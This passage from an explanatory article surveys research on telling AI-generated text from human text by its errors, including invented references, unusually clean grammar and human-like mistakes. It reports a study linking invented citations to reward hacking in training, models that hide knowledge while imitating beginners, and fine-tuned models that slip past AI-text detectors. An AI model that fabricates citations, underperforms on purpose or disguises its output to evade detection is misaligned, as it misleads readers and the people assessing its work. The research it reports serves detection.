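| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | 55% | GPT-4 | 18% |
| Naser | GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | GPT-5-mini | 11.4% |
| Naser | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% |
| Topaz and colleagues | All 26 models | 55.4% | Five models from 2026 | 35.3% |

OpenAI's models improved a lot in these tests, while Anthropic's small model got worse. Claude Opus 4.8 had a low rate of invented references in the biomedical test partly because it often declined to answer. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were invented.

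Comparing separate studies is riskier, because the subject alone can change the rate of invented references severalfold. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied less. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that ChatGPT-5 invented 7.1% of 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines, slightly below the 7.9% in an earlier study of GPT-4o mini. In *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, 15 of 45 references from a later version could not be matched to PubMed, the biomedical index. This doesn't show that the later version was worse, because the sample was small and the test was different.

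Web search reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found that ChatGPT-5 invented no references when asked for up to ten on cardiologists' questions. When asked for longer lists, it invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh entry. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers factual claims in general, gives an error rate of 12.9% for GPT-4o, 12.7% for o3, 9.6% for GPT-5's faster version and 4.5% for the version that reasons before answering. Wrong claims fell from roughly one per answer to one in every three answers.

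### New abilities, new mistakes

Detecting a model by its invented references depends more on how many appear per thousand words than on what share of its references are invented. A model that gives two references per thousand words and invents 40% of them produces an average of 0.8 invented references per thousand words. A model that gives ten and invents 10% produces one, so it is easier to detect even though each reference is more reliable.

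*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared 2026 models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Alibaba with their 2025 predecessors on research-level mathematics. The newer models cited far more references, so the number of invented references per answer rose in every pair, even where the share that were invented did not. *ResearchMath-14K* conjectures that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find. Without internet access, the models may keep citing and make up the references they would have retrieved.

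Training may also more directly create the habit of inventing citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to open models at several stages of training. Invented citations rose from 4.8% after the first round of training to 56.7% after the later rounds. Asking for citations made the later versions invent many more, but had no consistent effect on the earlier ones. Naboulsi also trained a scoring program on surface features of citations, not on whether the sources existed. It scored the later versions' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

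A training process that rewards citations without checking them could therefore encourage models to invent them. Naboulsi concludes that this is possible but unproven, since the later versions may just be better at following an instruction to cite. The exact rates are uncertain because a language model with web search judged which citations were real, and it sometimes failed to find real ones.

Search tools gave chatbots more occasion to cite web pages that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links from ten AI systems. They counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. The archive is incomplete, so the count may include a few real pages. Between 3% and 13% of links were invented. The rate was 4.8% for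 models with ordinary web search and 10.7% for "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports.

The worst system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, gave about 113 links per report and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15. With ordinary search, the same model invented fewer than one per answer. A report with 15 invented links is easy to flag, but this signature may not last. When Rao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and two newer models a tool for checking links, the share of broken links fell below 1% for each model.

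Another mistake, which is harder to see, is citing a real paper with the wrong co-authors. In the biomedical test, Topaz and colleagues found that only 51.7% of references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier had a correct list of authors. The rest usually had the right first author and invented co-authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers equally often, but Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of these references and Sonnet in 28.7%. A person who copies a reference from a database has little reason to make up its co-authors, so this could be a good signature, but nobody seems to have measured how often people do it.

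### When a lack of mistakes is a clue

If models make fewer mistakes than people, flawless text might point to AI. Suppose grammatical slips follow a Poisson distribution, with people averaging two per thousand words and a model averaging 0.1. The probability that a 1,500-word essay contains no slips is then e^(−3), or 5%, if a person wrote it, and e^(−0.15), or 86%, if the model did. An essay with no slips therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 17 in favour of AI.

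But most people now use a spelling and grammar checker. If the checker cuts their slips to 0.2 per thousand words, 74% of their essays will also be flawless, and the ratio will fall to about 1.2. A professional editor could have the same effect. Flawless text is therefore useful evidence only when the investigator knows how the person wrote it, for example by hand in an exam room.

Scarecrow offers a little evidence for the idea. At GPT-3's best settings, workers marked more grammar problems in the journalists' text than in the model's. But few of the marks on human text were real mistakes, and some came from advertisements and links that had ended up in the middle of an article.

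Unusual correctness is stronger evidence of AI generation where people reliably go wrong and have no software to help them. Westwood's survey agent passed nearly every attention check, and Dgani and colleagues could still use questions about cognitive biases to tell the newest models from people. Both studies used questions chosen in advance, whereas an ordinary essay contains few places where most people would have made a mistake, and a careful writer avoids those mistakes too.

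### Keeping a catalogue current

An investigator who relies on mistakes to identify AI output needs a catalogue of them, with rates for each model and for people. Results from older models are a poor guide to which mistakes are still useful for this. Stronger models' errors on puzzles were harder to tell from people's, and when a model was told to avoid the names it invented most often, it began using other names repeatedly.

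Detectors based on style have a similar problem. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) reports on separate detectors trained for every combination of seven models, four kinds of text and six ways of prompting. Stock phrases, placeholders and leftover formatting were first removed from the AI text. Each detector was nearly perfect on new texts from the combination it was trained on. But detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar did poorly on text from Llama, and some trained on scientific abstracts were only 57% accurate on news articles, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy also fell to between 80% and 89% when the prompt included three human-written examples.

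The researchers then compared these failures with changes in 80 features of language, such as past tenses and pronouns. Some features mattered a lot for one model and one kind of text, but none explained all the failures. Xia and colleagues therefore offer no short list of features that an investigator could safely reuse from one model to another. Naser's classifier for invented references lost much less accuracy on models it was not trained on, so some mistakes may transfer between models better than style does. The classifier still needs testing on models released since.

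Renewing the catalogue takes more work as mistakes become rarer. To estimate a rate to within about a third, a researcher needs roughly 30 examples of the mistake. If a model makes the mistake once per thousand words, the researcher has to generate and check about 30,000 words. If it makes the mistake once per ten thousand words, the total rises to about 300,000. The researcher also has to repeat the work for each new model and each kind of document. The rates for human writers need updating too, because people adopt new writing tools and pick up phrases from chatbots.

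Old entries are still worth keeping if each one records which model made the mistake and when. An examiner investigating a thesis from 2023 needs the error rates of the models available then, even if no later model makes those mistakes.

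## Training models to make human-like mistakes

A catalogue of mistakes also goes out of date if somebody trains a model to make different ones. Alan Turing discussed machines making deliberate mistakes in 1950. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* describes a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. One objection was that the interrogator could set arithmetic problems and identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy". Turing replied that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose to confuse the interrogator.

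In a sample conversation in Turing's paper, the interrogator asks for 34957 + 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105621. The correct total is 105721. Forgetting to carry from the tens column would produce the wrong hundreds digit. Turing doesn't mention the error, so it may have been a joke, an illustration or a slip. Language models tend to miss a carry when the carry potential is very close to 1. Here it is 11/10 + 11/100, or 1.21, so this is not a carry they would usually miss.

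Turing also saw how the trick could fail. A faulty machine, the paper suggests, would probably reveal itself by an unsuitable choice of mistake.

### Typos, personas and real errors

The crudest way to imitate human error is to run finished text through software that adds typos. Another way is to prompt a model to play a fallible person, such as a student who finds fractions hard. The most thorough way is to fine-tune the model on mistakes that real people made.

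Only fine-tuning on real mistakes gives the model evidence of how often people make each mistake, where they make it and which mistakes occur together. Software that inserts typos uses the rates its programmer chose. A model prompted to adopt a persona relies on what it has already learned about human error, much of which may come from textbooks' and teachers' descriptions of mistakes rather than from real examples.

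Mistakes that tend to occur together are particularly hard to fake. A writer who believes that "seperate" is the correct spelling will probably misspell it every time. If software misspelled each word independently with a 2% chance, then among texts that use "separate" five times, it would get all five wrong in only about three in a billion.

Writers also differ in how often they make typos. Suppose half are careful and average 0.5 typos per thousand words, while the other half are careless and average 3.5, so the overall average is two. Software that adds two typos per thousand words at random matches that average but not the variation between writers.

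| Typos in a 1,000-word essay | Added at random | Made by the two kinds of writer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 32% |
| 1 to 6 | 86% | 65% |
| 7 or more | 0.5% | 3% |

The difference wouldn't be visible in one essay, since both columns allow any number of typos. But if typos were random, about 14 in a hundred essays would have none, instead of 32.

### Whether ordinary models already err like students

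Even without special training, language models make mistakes that partly resemble students' mistakes. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared Llama and Qwen models with real students on 3,202 multiple-choice questions from six subject areas. When a model chose a wrong letter, it was the students' most common wrong answer 49–59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three wrong options. The probabilities that the models gave to the wrong letters correlated moderately with the students' choices, at 0.28 to 0.37 for models with at least 7 billion parameters. The correlation fell to between 0.13 and 0.18 when it was based on the probability of each answer's full text instead.

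To use this for detection, an investigator would also need to know how often students who answer wrongly pick the most common wrong answer, which the study doesn't report. In its worked example, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options, so the most common one accounts for 46% of wrong answers. If that were typical, and a model chose the most common wrong answer in 59% of its errors, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.3, so seeing that answer would be almost no evidence of whether a student or the model gave it.

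These results are compatible with the chemistry test on which chatbots avoided common misconceptions better than students did. A model may make such mistakes less often than students and still choose the most tempting wrong answer when it errs.

### Asking a model to fail

Most work on imitating mistakes comes from education. Teachers want practice at diagnosing errors, and test designers want to know how hard a new question is before any student sees it. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models, none with extra training, to write programs that would run but contain exactly one logic error. They compared the results with about 74,000 wrong submissions from an introductory course at Virginia Tech.

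The models differed widely in how closely their programs resembled the students'. The researchers counted the changes needed to turn the structure of each simulated program into that of the most similar student program. The average was 16 for Claude Sonnet 4 with its best prompt, but between 81 and 101 for GPT-5, depending on the prompt. The older GPT-4o came closer to the students than GPT-5 with every prompt, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at imitating a beginner.

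Two of the researchers then judged 401 programs without knowing the source. They took 84% of Claude Sonnet 4's programs for students' work. The study doesn't report how often they did the same with real students' programs, so the 84% alone doesn't show how well the imitation worked. If the rate for real students' programs was also 84%, their judgements didn't distinguish the two sources. If it was close to 100%, a verdict of "AI" was strong evidence that a program was AI-generated.

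They also rated the simulated errors as more plausible than the real ones (4.27 versus 3.78 out of 5). The types of error partly explain the difference.

| Main error in the program | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary error, such as stopping one step early | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstanding of the task | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Variable used outside its scope | 5.4% | 0% |
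| Other, including several faults at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

The model made tidy, textbook mistakes, while the students' programs often had several errors at once. A program in the "other" category was therefore about four times as likely to come from a student. Part of this difference comes from the instructions, which asked for exactly one error. On problems that students found harder, the simulated programs also resembled the students' work less.

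Personas at different levels of ability are even harder to control. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PS²*, tested prompts that described students at three, five or seven levels. With one type of prompt, the supposedly weakest students got the most questions right. Their own method blends two models, a strong one and a small one fine-tuned on wrong answers. At each step it mixes the scores from which the models calculate their probabilities:

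blended score = (1 − p) × weak model's score + p × strong model's score

The value of p sets the simulated student's ability. On a question with two possible answers, if the strong model gives the right answer a 90% chance and the weak model gives it 20%, an equal blend of the models gives it 60%. Blending kept the levels of ability in the right order. With p set from students' scores, its estimates of the difficulty of mathematics questions had a correlation of 0.44 to 0.45 with the real difficulties, compared with 0.36 to 0.38 for the best prompts.

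Adding random noise to the strong model caused more mistakes but made its answers less like those of real students on the study's main measure of distance. This supports Turing's point that the choice of mistake matters. However, GPT-4o wrote the wrong answers used to fine-tune the small model, so the small model learned from one model's imitation of student errors. Leaving out this fine-tuning made the simulated answers less realistic on two measures and slightly more realistic on a third.

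Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, tried to check invented mistakes for consistency. Their method, called MISTAKE, works in four steps:

1. A model proposes wrong answers to a question. For the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, which is 27, it might propose 17.
2. It infers a misconception that would explain the answer, such as the belief that the range is the largest number.
3. It answers the question again as a student with that misconception.
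4. If the same wrong answer comes back, the example gets extra weight in training.

The training used no real students' errors. Ross and Andreas tested the trained model on questions for which teachers had written the wrong options and described the misconception behind many of them. Given a misconception, the original Llama model picked the matching wrong answer 40.8% of the time, and training raised this to 44.4%. Random guessing among all four options would pick it 25% of the time. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, picked it 66.3% of the time, although it solved 92.4% of the questions correctly. All the models were better at solving the questions than at picking the wrong answer that matched a given misconception.

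### Chess engines that blunder like people

Chess has an enormous public record of people's mistakes and a rating of each player's skill, both of which education research usually lacks. Developers have also long weakened chess programs so that people can beat them, usually by limiting how many moves ahead the programs search.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether weakening a chess engine makes it play like a person, and found that a weakened engine can lose like a beginner but makes different mistakes. Fifteen weakened versions of Stockfish, a leading engine, predicted people's moves 33–41% of the time. The versions that searched furthest ahead generally predicted best, even for weak players, and every version predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves.

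The researchers then built Maia, which learned from human games instead of games against itself. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games by players of similar skill. The versions they reported in detail predicted 51–53% of moves correctly at the skill level where each did best, which was close to the level it had trained on. Maia was also better than Leela, another strong engine, at predicting human moves of nearly every quality, including blunders, which the study defined as moves that cut a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

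*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version called Maia-3, which raised the figure to 57.1%, up from 51.6% for the original Maia on the same test. Even a perfect imitator would score well short of 100%. If 60% of players choose one move in a position and 40% choose another, the best possible prediction is right 60% of the time. These scores therefore can't show how easily an investigator could tell Maia's games from a person's.

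Some differences from human play remain. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of teams that combine different players, found that Maia shared people's preference for captures and checks. People also tend to overlook backward moves, but Maia showed no aversion to them when compared with Leela.

Maia also lacks information about the clock. People blunder more when they are short of time, and Maia-3's training data leaves out most moves made under time pressure. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports that a model with access to the clock was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than Maia-3 at predicting moves overall, and 4.9 points more accurate in severe time trouble. Scrambling the timing information removed most of the 4.9-point gain. *Otter* (2026) similarly reports that its model's accuracy rose from 47.6% when it saw only the position to 55.2% when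 it also had information about time and earlier moves.

A chess model that imitates human play but doesn't account for the time players have left will probably spread its blunders too evenly through a game. A language model imitating a student could likewise spread its errors too evenly through an essay, since a tired student may make more slips in the last pages, but nobody seems to have tested this.

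### Centaur and psychology experiments

Centaur is the closest equivalent of Maia among language models. Binz, Akata and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). The training scored the model only on how well it predicted people's responses, so it learned to predict poor choices as well as good ones.

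Centaur assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of about 64% to the choices made by people who were not in its training data, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialised psychological models. Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own in three experiments, feeding its earlier choices back to it. In one, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In another, its strategies varied much as people's did, which would not happen if it imitated only the average person.

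These are the best signs so far that training can reproduce the spread of human behaviour as well as its average. They also suggest that such training could undermine the cognitive bias questions Dgani and colleagues used to detect AI respondents, though nobody appears to have tested Centaur on those questions. Binz and colleagues did not train a classifier to tell Centaur's choices from people's, which would be the direct test.

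Centaur can still be distinguished from people on tasks outside the experiments it was trained on. *Science* reported in 2025 that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people typically recall about seven.

### Models fine-tuned on one author

Work on imitating writers' style is more advanced than work on imitating their mistakes. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three chatbots to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on one living author's complete works.

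| Source of the passage | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0% | 0% |
| Chatbots with a detailed prompt | 97% | 91% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 3% | 0% |

Pangram's failure to flag a passage was strong evidence that a prompted chatbot had not written it, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.03. For the fine-tuned models the ratio was 0.97, so the lack of a flag was almost no evidence. Readers with creative-writing training strongly preferred the human passages to the prompted ones, but they preferred the fine-tuned passages to the human ones.

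There were only 30 fine-tuned passages, one for each author, so 3% is a single passage. The true rate could be as high as about 15%, though even that would be a very large drop. The detectors were the ones available in 2025, and their makers may have since trained them on this kind of text.

Published books are edited, so fine-tuning on them taught the models very little about typos or grammatical slips. It mostly removed stylistic markers such as clichés. Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between a high detector score and trained readers' dislike of a passage. Afterwards, they accounted for about 1%.

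### Which signatures would survive

Fine-tuning mainly changes the behaviour that the training examples cover. The table gives a judgement of how fine-tuning a chatbot on a large collection of unedited student essays would affect each signature. No study has done this and then checked for each signature.

| Signature | Would it disappear? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases and clichés | Mostly | Training on single authors has already done this |
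| Unusually clean spelling and grammar | Mostly | The essays contain real slips |
| Unusual patterns of right and wrong answers | Partly | Essays contain few test questions |
| Misaligned digits in long sums | Probably not | Essays contain few long sums, and the tokenizer usually stays the same |
| Invented references | Probably not | The text of a reference doesn't show whether the source exists |
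| Citation codes from chat software | No | They come from the software and careless copying |

Training a model on student essays might even make invented references more common. The essays contain many references that the model has seen rarely or never, so training rewards it for writing a specific author, title and year without having learned which ones are real. This is an inference from Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts, but it fits Naboulsi's finding that later training can greatly increase the share of invented citations.

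A developer could also train the model not to invent references, or connect it to a library database. That would make the model more accurate, which is a different goal from making it more human-like. Students misquote titles and get years wrong, so an essay with perfect references but many spelling mistakes could also look suspicious.

### Errors that don't fit the writer

A mismatch of this kind has helped solve at least one crime. The linguist Roger Shuy examined a ransom note that misspelled "cops" as "kops" and "can" as "kan" but spelled harder words such as "precious" correctly. Shuy concluded that an educated person was pretending to be uneducated. The note also used "devil strip", a local term around Akron, Ohio, for the grass between pavement and road. The police had an educated suspect from Akron, who confessed.

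The writer had changed the spelling of a few words and overlooked the rest. A model imitating a weak student could make the same kind of error by misspelling easy words in an essay whose argument is far beyond that student.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, found a reason to expect this. They studied Maia-2, a single chess engine that can imitate players at 11 skill levels. They chose positions in which it blundered at the lowest setting and found the best move at higher ones, then trained simple classifiers to detect from its internal activity whether each of 172 concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, was present on the board. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time at every skill setting.

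The engine was therefore still detecting threats that it failed to act on. When the researchers retrained only its final layer, the share of best moves in the lowest band rose from 14% to 83%. A real beginner often hasn't noticed the threat. But this evidence comes from inside the model, and an investigator with only a list of moves or a finished essay can't see it. Maia-2 learned to keep this knowledge from showing in its predictions well enough to predict beginners' moves, and a language model with enough real examples might do the same.

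Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt (2012) noted in *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online* that methods for identifying authors did no better than guessing when writers hid their own style or copied somebody else's. But a classifier could still tell the disguised texts from ordinary ones, scoring 96.6% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

That result may not carry over to models. The volunteers were amateurs who could attend to only a few features of their writing at once, whereas fine-tuning adjusts many features together. The passages imitating authors show that a general-purpose detector may find little after fine-tuning. An investigator might have more success comparing a suspicious essay with the same student's supervised work, because an imitation of students in general would lack that student's own habits.

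### Whether readers trust typos

Readers have long taken typos as a sign of a human writer. In 1991 a program won the first Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test, and *The Economist* attributed its success partly to its imitation of human typing errors. *Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that people judged a chat partner more human if it corrected a typo than if it made none or left one uncorrected. Westwood's survey agent also made typos and corrected them.

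Not everyone holds this belief, as the contradictory answers in the Vermont survey showed. Readers can also be wrong about what a human error looks like. In the Java study, judges rated a model's tidy mistakes as more plausible than students' real ones.

Errors are reasonable evidence of human authorship as long as few AI texts contain them. If a certain kind of grammatical error appears in 60% of essays by students writing in a second language and 2% of AI essays, and 10% of the essays being checked are AI-generated, then finding the error in an essay lowers the probability of AI authorship from 10% to about 0.4%. If a fifth of the AI essays came from models that made the error as often as the students do, that probability would be about 2.5%.

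The slip would still be evidence in the student's favour, but much weaker. If every AI essay came from such a model, the slip would be no evidence, and the probability would stay at 10%. Second-language writers would lose the most, since their ordinary mistakes are currently some of the best evidence that they did their own work.
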